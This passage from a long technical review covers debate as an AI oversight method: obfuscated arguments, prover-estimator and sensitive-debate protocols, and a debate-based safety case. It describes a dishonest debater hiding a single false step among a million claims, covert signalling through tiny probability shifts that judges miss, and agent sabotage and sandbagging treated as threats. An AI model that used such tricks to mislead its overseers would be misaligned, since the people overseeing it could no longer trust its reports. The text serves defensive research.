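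The evidence for this effect is limited. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that someone could get good at writing them with practice. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, and suggest that debaters may well drift towards it in some settings. They may be right, but these experiments used human debaters who were deliberately trying to break the rules, so they didn't test whether models that learn to win would do the same.

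### What the judge sees

An argument is obfuscated if it meets four conditions:

- Its conclusion is wrong, and both debaters know it.
- It is invalid because of a small number of flawed steps.
- It is so large that nobody is likely to find a flaw by going through it in any simple way.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are.

The honest debater can then say only that every step has a small chance of being wrong. According to Google DeepMind's plan for safe AI development, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent of such an argument can do no better than random guessing.

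Now suppose the honest debater gives a long argument for a true conclusion. A few mistakes would ruin this argument as well, and it is also too long to search. The dishonest debater says it contains enough mistakes to make it worthless, but can't say where they are.

The judge sees almost the same thing whether the argument is honest or obfuscated. One debater says a complicated argument is very unlikely to contain a serious mistake, and the other says it probably contains one somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be right if the argument is honest, and almost certainly right if it is obfuscated.

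The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the other side would have found a mistake by now if there were one. But this may not be true, or the honest debater may not know whether it is. Even if the honest debater does know, that knowledge may come only from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to put into an argument.

No simple instruction to the judge solves this problem. Under the 2019 rules, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw, so obfuscated arguments could win. If judges rejected any argument that might contain a hidden flaw, long honest arguments would lose. Irving and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2018. They wanted judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and can justify it, but saw that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know the answer.

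Judges can't simply distrust long arguments either, because the honest arguments about physics were long too. Some trees had around 30 claims with less than half the argument written out. At that point, the largest disagreement over any claim at the end of a branch was between about 100 percent and 96 percent. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99 percent sure in order to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too demanding.

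### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits from an old code-breaking challenge, is the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, so both debaters can be certain that the factors exist even though neither can name one.

Suppose that the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs one of these tests, which gives the answer "composite", and defends the test with a proof in two steps:

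1. A certain lemma is true.
2. The lemma implies that the test is never wrong when it identifies a number as composite.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and also gives an argument in two steps:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The trick works only if the two steps seem about equally likely to be false. Limiting the search to numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 helps, because exactly one of its two prime factors is in that range. The honest debater knows that one of the steps is false, but not which one. A debater who could always tell could factor RSA-2048, since about 1,024 such choices would narrow the range to a single number.

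The dishonest debater can likewise complain that one of the honest proof's two steps must be wrong but that it is impossible to tell which. If both sides keep expanding their arguments, each branch ends in a claim that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. The honest debater's claims always hold up, and the dishonest debater's fail only in the extremely rare case where the debate reaches the factor.

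In the earlier prime-counting debate, Bob won because he knew which half contained the extra prime. Here the honest debater has to guess and has almost no chance of guessing right a thousand times in a row.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The proof that the test works is fairly short, and a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Failing to find a mistake is therefore good evidence for the proof, while failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. Judges could also learn to distrust any argument that depends on factoring. But other honest arguments are much longer than this proof, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

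Barnes and colleagues had an earlier example that doesn't need cryptography. Suppose the debaters can count certain objects exactly in small intervals but can only estimate the number in large ones. They also know the exact count for one very large interval. The dishonest debater claims eight more than that, splits the interval in half, and raises both estimates slightly so that they add up to the false total. On average, each half is then four too high, and after another split each quarter is two too high. After ten splits, there are 1,024 small intervals with roughly eight errors among them. An honest debater who has to choose at random would find an error less than 1 percent of the time.

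### One false statement among a million

In formal logic, a debater can hide a single false statement among as many true ones as needed. Suppose that F is false and the dishonest debater wants to prove it. Barnes and Christiano's construction starts with some statement A that seems 50 percent likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A
2. A ⇒ F

The arrow means "implies". Together, the claims prove F, so one of them has to be false. If A is true, claim 2 is false, and if A is false, claim 1 is false.

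The dishonest debater then defends each claim in the same way, using two more statements, B and C, that are also 50 percent likely:

- 1.1: B ⇒ A
- 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Exactly one of these four is false:

| If A is | and | then the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
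| True | C is false | 2.2 |

In logic, "(B ⇒ A) ⇒ A" is equivalent to "if B is false, then A", so claims 1.1 and 1.2 are just an argument by cases, in which A follows whether B is true or false. An "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so one of the two claims is automatically true. The error is in the other claim, and neither debater knows which one that is.

Each further level doubles the number of claims, but only one of them is false. With 20 levels, the bottom of the tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 claims. A judge who checked 1,000 of them at random would find the false one about 0.1 percent of the time. To have an even chance of finding it, the judge would need to check more than half a million.

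Finding no errors in all 1,000 checks also doesn't help the judge much. A judge who started by thinking the argument was equally likely to be honest or obfuscated would now be about 50.02 percent sure it was honest. An honest debater who split a true claim by cases would produce a tree of the same shape with no false leaves.

A debater who could find out whether A is true would know which half of the tree to attack. Each further answer would halve the search again, and 20 answers would identify the false leaf. The construction therefore needs statements that neither debater can settle, while the judge can still check any single leaf. The binary digits of RSA-2048's smaller factor have both properties, since hardly any are known but anyone can test a complete set with one division. It isn't clear how many ordinary questions are like this.

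### Small arguments and robust arguments

The theorems showing that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected real models to have this, but hoped they would have compact ways of thinking about problems whose full solutions would be exponentially long if written in terms a person could follow. The debaters would then spell out only the part in dispute.

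They came to see this hope as too optimistic and fell back to the complexity class MA, where the proofs are short. They did so because debaters' failure to find a flaw is little evidence that an argument is sound unless they could have found one. If finding a flaw requires going through the whole argument, the argument has to be short enough for the debaters to do that. But then a debater could write out the whole argument and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read it, without a complicated debate.

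*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a formal account of this loss. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each a shortcut that takes 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. If an opponent can point to a bad shortcut, the model has to explain only that one, so the debate takes about 2,000 steps. If the opponent doesn't know which shortcut is bad, somebody has to explain all of them, which takes about a million steps.

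Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if random checking would have exposed any flaw that makes it fail. This can be true if the argument is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or if it is robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. For example, if at least a tenth of the steps would have to be wrong, 50 random checks would miss all the wrong steps only about 0.5 percent of the time.

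This still allows arguments that no unaided person could follow, as long as they are small compared with the computation used in training. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. Experts can often be 90 percent confident in an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. They have better concepts than the layperson, and they may trust those concepts because of experience rather than any argument.

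Researchers still take the problem seriously. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, treats it as the main way a debate could reach a different result from the fully expanded argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) still describes it as a major obstacle for earlier work on debate protocols.

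### The version for amplification

Amplification's subquestions can cause the same problem even without a dishonest debater. In the discussion of Barnes and Christiano's post, Barnes explained that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer.

Suppose the person, H, wants to know whether a large number is prime, and asks the model, X, whether the number has a factor in each of 1,000 ranges. X can't factor large numbers, but it has learned that "no" is nearly always the right answer to such questions, so it answers "no" all 1,000 times. H concludes that the number is prime. If the number is actually the product of two large primes, at least 998 of X's answers are right, but H's conclusion is wrong. Distillation then trains the next model to give this wrong answer.

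Voting wouldn't help, because every copy of X would answer "no". H could get the right answer from the same X by asking it to run a primality test, which breaks into steps that X can do. But H may not know which questions X can answer. Barnes argued that nobody can always tell a good decomposition from an obfuscated one without unpacking the entire tree.

An HCH tree big enough to test every possible factor wouldn't make this mistake, because some copy of the person would get the right one and notice that it divides the number. The problem is therefore an objection to the hope that a model trained on small pieces of the tree will give the same answer as the whole tree, not to HCH as a definition of good judgment.

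### Possible ways out

The obvious response is to let the debaters argue about whether an argument is suspicious. Barnes and Christiano looked for signs that would identify obfuscated arguments. One possible sign is that the argument isn't the debater's real reason for believing the answer, but this can also be true of an honest expert who reached the answer by an intuitive shortcut and has to build a longer argument for the judge.

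Experts may still notice that something is wrong. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, it might look suspicious if someone avoided an argument about energy, which is usually simpler, and made a complicated one about forces instead. But in quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Most judges would be in this position on most subjects, and an honest debater who only has a feeling that one approach is cleaner than another may not be able to persuade them.

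Another reader suggested that both debaters write out a complete argument at the start, in language the judge can understand, and then quote from each other's text. If the honest debater called a sentence unsupported, the other debater would have to quote the sentences that support it. The reply was that this works and is close to how the researchers would expect to run debates in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough to write out in full, so it can't handle problems beyond MA. That limit may be acceptable for many practical tasks, but accepting it means giving up the original aim of checking a huge argument by following a single path through it.

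The reader who asked whether other experts had looked for the flaws also wondered whether the problem was specific to physics. No experiment has settled this, and there are arguments both ways. People may be naturally bad at writing obfuscated arguments, so the human debates may understate how well a model could do it. But a debater has to spread the chance of error over many steps, and a reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that this may be unusually easy with prime factors. In other subjects, a debater who lied this way might soon contradict themselves. If researchers could work out which subjects allow such arguments, judges could be more careful in those subjects.

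One answer to this suggestion was that weak obfuscation is probably common. For example, a debater asked for the best plan can offer the best one found so far while suspecting that more work would turn up a better one. In most such cases, the opponent can win by spending more time on the problem, and researchers can test for this by checking whether the result depends on which side has more resources. Factoring is harder to deal with because extra effort produces no partial progress.

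Some disagreements may not come down to individual steps. Another reader pointed out that people with different worldviews often have an answer to every objection, so they will never agree on which step is wrong. This is a serious problem for political debate, but probably less of one when both debaters are copies of the same model with the same background knowledge, though the judge's worldview would still matter.

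### Knowledge from reasoning and knowledge from patterns

Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to learn anything that a model knows. Their working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways of knowing things. A model can reason step by step, as in logic or computation, or it can learn patterns from data and apply them to new cases. Obfuscated arguments limit how much step-by-step reasoning debate can check, and debate is much worse at checking learned patterns.

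The researchers had already seen a small example of this in 2019, when they tried a question about the odd behavior of slinkies. Videos clearly showed what happens, but none of the debaters could easily explain why. The researchers dropped the question because they didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only reason was that people had seen it happen.

A large model may have a great deal of knowledge like this. Suppose one debater says a certain kind of physics problem is better approached through energy than through forces, because that has worked better in the past, and the other debater says the opposite. In principle, the first could claim that the energy method did well on each half of the training data and invite the other to challenge one of the halves. But a model doesn't record how well each habit worked on each example, so neither debater would know which half to challenge.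 An honest appeal to experience would then be as hard to check as an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, or look for reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without defending it in a debate each time. They turned to the second approach, particularly imitative generalization, which they thought would be easier to study through theory or machine learning experiments than through more debates between people. By the time of the 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes was no longer working on debate.

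## Debate protocols designed to defeat obfuscated arguments

The problem of obfuscated arguments gave theorists a definite goal, which was to find rules under which an honest debater can beat a liar without using far more computation than the liar. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the first such rules in November 2023. Their protocol works by giving up the shortcut that had made debate attractive. Protocols from 2025 and 2026 restore part of that shortcut, but only for arguments that still hold if they contain a few mistakes.

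### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* treats human judgment as an oracle that answers any question in one step. A task is then a list of instructions, some of which call the oracle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions might be to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a statistical analysis. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgment, so the second instruction calls the oracle once for every study.

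Suppose the whole job takes T steps. People can't answer thousands of questions for every training example, so the debaters predict the answers:

1. Alice follows the instructions and writes down every step, including what she thinks a person would answer each time.
2. Bob points to one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one question to a person. If the step is right, Alice wins.

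Bob can locate Alice's mistake by following the same instructions himself and pointing to the first place where his record differs from hers. If the instructions take T steps, an honest debater needs only slightly more than T (the extra factor is logarithmic), even against a liar with unlimited computation. The same rules work when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Alice first writes down her answer, such as a research plan with a justification, and the debate covers the steps for checking it.

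People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the full version of the protocol uses an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. Alice states a probability for each step. She and Bob then produce a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to turn the probability into an answer. If Bob objects to a probability, the judge samples human answers to that question and compares their average with the probability Alice stated.

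This version needs a further assumption, because errors of 1/T at each of T steps can add up and change the conclusion. The theorem requires the instructions to be K-Lipschitz, which means that a small shift in the oracle's probabilities changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The number of samples then depends on K but not on T. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with explicit constants, which for K = 1 require about 20 million human answers to a single disputed question. Constants in proofs are often much larger than necessary, but the number also grows with K², and in the worst case K is about as large as T, so the protocol would not reduce the judge's work.

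The more basic drawback is that Alice must write out the entire argument in steps a person can judge. For a large piece of AI-written code, this would mean documentation that answered every possible objection in advance.

### How little the judge has to read

The 2023 theorem counts the questions put to people, while *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that the judge reads from the question and the transcript.

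Suppose a circuit with about a million logic gates computes the right answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes 20 bits, then the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, which makes 23 bits in total. In general, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates.

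The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, has at most 2^ℓ positions they could ever look at. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, 2^ℓ must be at least n. For a question of a million bits, ℓ is at least 20. Letting the judge choose positions at random would save at most three bits.

The main theorem is that judges can settle a problem by reading O(log n) bits if and only if the problem is in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short fixed hint for each question length. In the proof, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the judge's reasoning about that debate, and Bob points to a mistake in the reasoning. The paper's conclusion gives about 20 bits for a million-bit question, whatever the problem, but the theorem allows a constant multiple of that. For example, if judging the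 debate took a circuit with n³ gates, the bound would be 63 bits.

Even 63 bits is very little for a judge to read, but these debaters have unlimited computation, so Bob can always find the bad gate and the obfuscated arguments problem never arises. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so few bits if the debaters had realistic limits on computation. A human judge would also need to understand what the bits meant, and the theorem doesn't account for that work.

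### Calling a bluff

In recursive debate, Alice expands only the step that Bob challenges, so the debaters do not have to write out the whole argument. But if the argument is obfuscated, Bob cannot tell which step to challenge.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests one way for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number has no factor in any of a thousand ranges, although she has no way to know. Bob multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the ranges for this new number. Bob knows the factors and the copy hasn't seen the debate, so he can catch it if it confidently gives the same false answer.

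For this to work, Bob must be able to make up questions with answers that only he knows, and they must look the same as the questions in the real debate. He can do this for some questions but not others. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards from the output. If the question is which input gives a certain output, Bob can pick an input first and compute the output from it. But if the question is what to add to a random string so that its hash meets a fixed target, as in the puzzles that secure Bitcoin, picking the answer first doesn't help.

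A reader also asked what would stop the copy from answering "I don't know." The reply was that that answer should count against Alice only if Bob's question is about as hard as the original one, and that nobody had found a useful way to state this condition.

### Prover-estimator debate on a small example

A programmer who reviews a giant Python function can be fairly sure that it has bugs without being able to point to any. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) uses this example to explain a protocol that rewards a reviewer for this kind of knowledge. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely the parts are to be true.

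Take the number 221, which is 13 × 17, and pretend that it is too large for either debater to factor. Both can still run a fast test which shows that it isn't prime. If Alice wants to argue that it is prime anyway, the debate might go like this:

1. Alice answers "prime." Bob has run the test, so he gives "prime" a probability of 0.
2. Alice splits her claim into four parts. She says that 221 has no factor from 2 to 4, none from 5 to 7, none from 8 to 10 and none from 11 to 14. It isn't necessary to go higher, because a number that isn't prime always has a factor no larger than its square root.
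3. Bob knows that exactly one part is false but not which one, so he gives each of the four possibilities a probability of 1/4. This makes each part 75 percent likely to be true.
4. The protocol checks whether Bob's new estimates fit his old one. It draws a set of answers according to his probabilities. The set always contains one false part, so it always implies "not prime", as he said at the start. Alice gains nothing from this check.
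5. Alice picks one part and says whether Bob's 75 percent is too low or too high. The judge finds out whether that part is true, and Alice gains or loses the size of Bob's error.

| Part Alice picks | She says "too low" | She says "too high" |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three true parts | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| The false part (11 to 14) | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Average if she has to guess | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier recursive debates, Bob had to find the range containing the factor, and he would have succeeded only a quarter of the time. This protocol instead requires Alice to find a mistake in Bob's estimates, which she can't do reliably without knowing where her own argument fails. If she divides the range again, Bob can spread his doubt over the new parts in the same way.

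Alice also gets a small reward at the start for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, which makes honesty worthwhile. She would have received it for answering "not prime."

Bob has to give probabilities for whole combinations of answers, because four separate figures of 75 percent would be ambiguous. If the parts were independent, they would all be true about 32 percent of the time, but Bob knows that they are never all true together. In the 2025 version of the protocol, Bob estimated the probability of each part given the answers to the earlier ones. That version defined stability using these conditional estimates, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the corrected version in July 2026.

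### Why honest arguments have to be stable

Bob's tactic also works against honest arguments. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 100 steps, all of which have to be true. A dishonest Bob can give her conclusion a probability of 0 and say that exactly one step is wrong, with any of them equally likely to be the wrong one. He therefore gives each step a 99 percent chance of being true. Alice can pick any step and truthfully say that his estimate is too low, but she gains only 0.01, even though he was completely wrong about the conclusion.

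An honest Bob would give the same estimates for an obfuscated argument with 100 steps, so no rule based on those estimates can separate the two cases. Alice has to offer an argument that would force Bob to make a larger error.

An argument from many studies can do this. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 90 studies support it, and 60 do. To deny the conclusion, Bob has to claim that at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. However he spreads his doubt, he must give at least one of the 60 a probability of 75 percent or less. Alice can pick that study and gain at least 0.25.

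The stability condition measures this difference with a number, ρ. Suppose each part of an argument has the wrong answer with probability at most ε, and the errors can be related in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. In the drug example, ρ is 4, and for the proof with 100 steps, it is 100.

The stakes go up by a factor of ρ each round, so Bob can't profit by lying early and correcting himself later. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, the reward for agreeing at the start has a weight of 1/256, the first check 1/64, the next two 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's final decision 1. If Bob's first estimate is wrong, he gains at most 1/256 of the error at the start and loses at least 1/64 of it later. An honest Alice with a stable argument can always get an average reward of at least 1/256.

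Stability is necessary for completeness but not for soundness. Without it, an honest Alice may fail to earn her reward. A lying Alice who can't find her own mistake will average about zero whether or not the argument is stable. If the only honest argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim, which loses a correct answer but doesn't produce a false one.

Requiring stability could still rule out many arguments, such as mathematical proofs, which one bad step usually ruins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a proof checker such as Lean verify the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest. They expect stability to be common in science and law, where conclusions often rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

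Brown-Cohen and Irving note that a stable version of an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each of the basic claims. The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by taking a vote among several of them. But somebody has to know that the evidence is independent, and it isn't clear how well human judges can tell.

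### What the theorem guarantees

The soundness theorem promises that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who can hold her average payoff close to what her correct answers earn. If q is the number of parts in each split, n the length of the question, d the number of rounds and η the permitted error, the size of this Bob grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where each operation may consult a copy of Alice. With four parts per split, 2^(3q) is 4,096. With ten parts it is about a billion, so the splits have to be small. A single vote over 90 studies would be hopeless. The permitted error also has to be smaller than the honest reward, which makes 1/η² more than 65,000 in the example with three rounds.

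The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. If Alice can tell his estimates from the truth, her method shows how to correct the estimates. After a limited number of corrections, she can no longer tell the difference. But nobody can build Bob this way, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists, and training would have to find him by other means.

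A second theorem shows that Alice will be right more than 1 − 5ε of the time if she can answer all of her own subquestions and has a stable argument on nearly every question, where ε depends on how nearly these conditions hold. This is true in a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. They add that developers could use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training had worked, though it would be misleading if Bob had fallen behind.

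All of this holds on average over many questions, but Alice may well get away with a false claim about 221, since she has a three in four chance of picking a part that is true.

### A simpler protocol for the same arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, covers exactly the same stable arguments with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob checks whether the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the parts, and if it is, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with odds that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part. A person judges the last remaining claim.

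In the drug example, Bob picks one of the 60 studies that Alice says are favorable. If her conclusion is false, at least 15 of them don't support it, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim even if he has no idea which studies are bad. If Alice had said that 50 out of 99 studies were favorable, a single mistake would change the result and ρ would be 50. Bob could then object that the argument is too sensitive.

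A debate with d rounds catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is at least 1 in 64, so 300 such debates would miss a false claim less than 1 percent of the time. By comparison, checking a full tree of the same depth with 90 parts at every split would mean judging 729,000 claims.

The guarantees are also stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They hold for every individual question, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that each does best by following the rules whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate needs a Bob who adapts to Alice, which, according to the paper, will probably make training harder and less stable.

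The paper also proves that any method that uses human judgment as a black box must ask a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ if every split in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different. In the example above, a checker would need at least 52 questions to be right 90 percent of the time. This holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help.

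In 2020, Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if random checks would have exposed any flaw that makes it fail. The October protocol is a form of random checking with the odds worked out exactly, and the lower bound shows that no protocol can do much better without a new kind of assumption. One possible way to do better is to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which this protocol hardly does. Another is to look inside the black box. Some famous results about interactive proofs rely on this, but for human judgment it would require something like reading a person's source code.

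If arguments have to be this robust, debate may not need a second debater. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) get comparable guarantees from a single prover when the computation tolerates errors in a small fraction of its steps. Their method requires a full description of the computation in advance, whereas in debate Alice can construct the argument as she goes.

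### Barnes and the protocol's authors

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced prover-estimator debate, Barnes called the technical work impressive but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading. The July 2026 revision kept the title, although its abstract uses the weaker word "mitigate".

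Irving agreed with Barnes. Jacob Pfau, Irving's colleague at the UK AI Security Institute, asked for the reasoning and suggested that Barnes might already have known that the problem affects only completeness, in which case the theorem could still be important news for most other people. Barnes had always seen it that way, since a judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original question was how to recognize the honest arguments among them. Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post.

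Barnes seems right about this. The proof behind the primality test depends on every lemma in a chain, so the protocol would reject it in that form, along with the false argument about factors. The theorem is still progress, since a judge can now safely accept stable arguments without expanding them in full. But the October lower bound supports Barnes, because it shows that no protocol of the same kind could safely accept the unstable ones.

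One of the two hopes Barnes still saw was that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice. They may be hard to construct for most claims, or honest debaters may usually be able to find a short, stable argument. Barnes thought the people in the 2019 physics debates might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But there are probably exceptions, such as a model that has learned to translate without ever seeing a translation.

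The other hope is a protocol that can distinguish cases where the debaters could find a flaw if there were one from cases where they couldn't. Mathematicians can often see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but nobody can tell at a glance whether a range of numbers contains a factor of a large number. With such a protocol, judges could accept some long and fragile arguments. But Barnes didn't expect it to solve ELK, because a model may know things for which it has no argument a person could understand.

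Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes they have the same knowledge, as two copies of one model would, and that Bob may need to see Alice's context or reasoning. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may win with arguments that Bob can't handle.

### Experiments with debate

Experiments have mostly tested simpler forms of debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* cites three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which debate made judges more accurate. In one of them, Arnesen, Rein and Michael used self-play to train language models to win debates. The debaters in all three studies had information that the judges lacked. Parrish and colleagues in 2022 and Kenton and colleagues in 2024 didn't find the same benefit when debaters had little or no such advantage.

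Most of this work used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, with few rounds of splitting. A debater who can see the passage can often settle a dispute by quoting it. Obfuscation becomes a danger when the argument is too long to check, so these experiments can't show much about it. Irving similarly said in the discussion with Barnes that later experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem.

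A debate-like method helped train the mathematics model DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), with one model criticizing a proof and another criticizing the criticism. This is encouraging for debate in general. But proofs are typical unstable arguments, so the method relies on critics finding the bad step, which Bob can't do when an argument is obfuscated.

Barnes wanted future experiments to use well-trained human judges who study each question closely, and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably. Many studies test only whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which requires many examples, so each has to be quick and shallow. Pfau proposed asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a correct proof that the book doesn't use, so the honest one would have to argue about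 which proof is more natural. It is hard to say what independent evidence that a proof is more natural would look like, so this question is a good test of whether stable arguments are easy to find.

The July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper still describes the protocol's use in training language models as the central empirical question. It suggests a looser version in which Alice proposes and defends an answer, Bob looks for flaws, and both go through the argument and say whether each step seems true. The probabilities the models assign to the word "true" or "false" could serve as the estimates.

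### Winning honestly with another aim

All of these protocols try to make the right answer win. Holland and colleagues ask what else a debater can do while winning. In their example, Alice correctly argues in a debate that a bridge is unsafe. She also chooses her evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause.

They work out a mathematical version for doubly-efficient debate. Alice must state a probability at every step, but the judge tolerates small errors because samples of human answers are never exact. She can secretly send a "yes" by raising each probability slightly, or a "no" by lowering it. With K = 1, she can shift every estimate by up to 1/2,400 without changing her chance of winning by more than about 1.3 percentage points.

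A single shift of this size reveals almost nothing. But if each step is genuinely uncertain, the total information grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. Ignoring constants, someone with the transcript could recover the answer after about six million steps. Larger shifts would send the answer in fewer steps, but Bob would be more likely to catch them.

As a partial remedy, Bob can also challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in this average, so a steady push in one direction becomes easier to detect. With W = 10,000, the check detects a steady shift of 1/15,000. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60 percent of the time, and an Alice who uses the shift wins less than 1 percent of the time. However, the judge has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only this trick. A debater who raised some estimates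 and lowered others in a prearranged pattern could keep the average error near zero.

### Obfuscation in the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a certain setting. The UK AI Security Institute's May 2025 sketch of one covers an AI agent that does AI research in a data center with no outside connection. The agent works for about 12 hours at a time, replacing one to two weeks of human labor, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

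*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low in use, because training continues.
4. The few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. Nobody can compare the agent's answers directly with the truth, so the sketch compares them with the result of an impossibly large debate. This imaginary debate expands every argument and counterargument, and a simulated human judge decides each branch. It plays much the same role as HCH. The developer has to show that real debates reach nearly the same answers as the imaginary debate, and that the imaginary debate's answers are mostly true. Obfuscated arguments can make the answers of real debates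 differ from those of the imaginary one.

The sketch calls for a mathematical proof at this point, and the hope was that prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, would supply it. But the protocol only approximates the imaginary debate, so the conclusions also have to hold despite small errors. This is the stability assumption, and the sketch leaves the space for evidence blank. The system gives no answer to questions where stability fails, so if it fails for most of the questions that researchers care about, the system is safe but not very useful.

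Even a perfect solution to obfuscation would leave several gaps. The agent might deliberately avoid trying strategies that training would reward, and nobody knows how to rule this out. Alice could also change the meaning of a word between parts of an argument. Prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, does nothing to prevent this.

The judges may also have consistent biases. One commenter on the protocol imagined judges who always find cheerful claims more probable, which Alice could exploit in how she words the parts. Irving replied that debate and amplification are both ways to speed up a huge computation, so if biased people make the full computation go wrong, speeding it up won't normally help. He thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of bias, but he called this a big issue. He was particularly concerned because many organizations plan to use such methods to automate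 safety research, and people like to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work.

The sketch expresses doubt that current techniques could support a strong safety case of this kind. It also questions whether step-by-step arguments can support every true answer, even with perfect judges, because a sense of which experiment is worth running may rest on learned patterns.

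## The demand that an overseer know what the model knows

A model with a good sense of which experiments are worth running knows something its judges don't, and it may have no argument for it that they could follow. Christiano worried about this kind of gap before the debate experiments. Between 2016 and 2021, he and his coauthors proposed several versions of the requirement that a model's overseer know what the model knows. The versions differ in how much the overseer must know and what counts as knowing it.

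### Judging a single action

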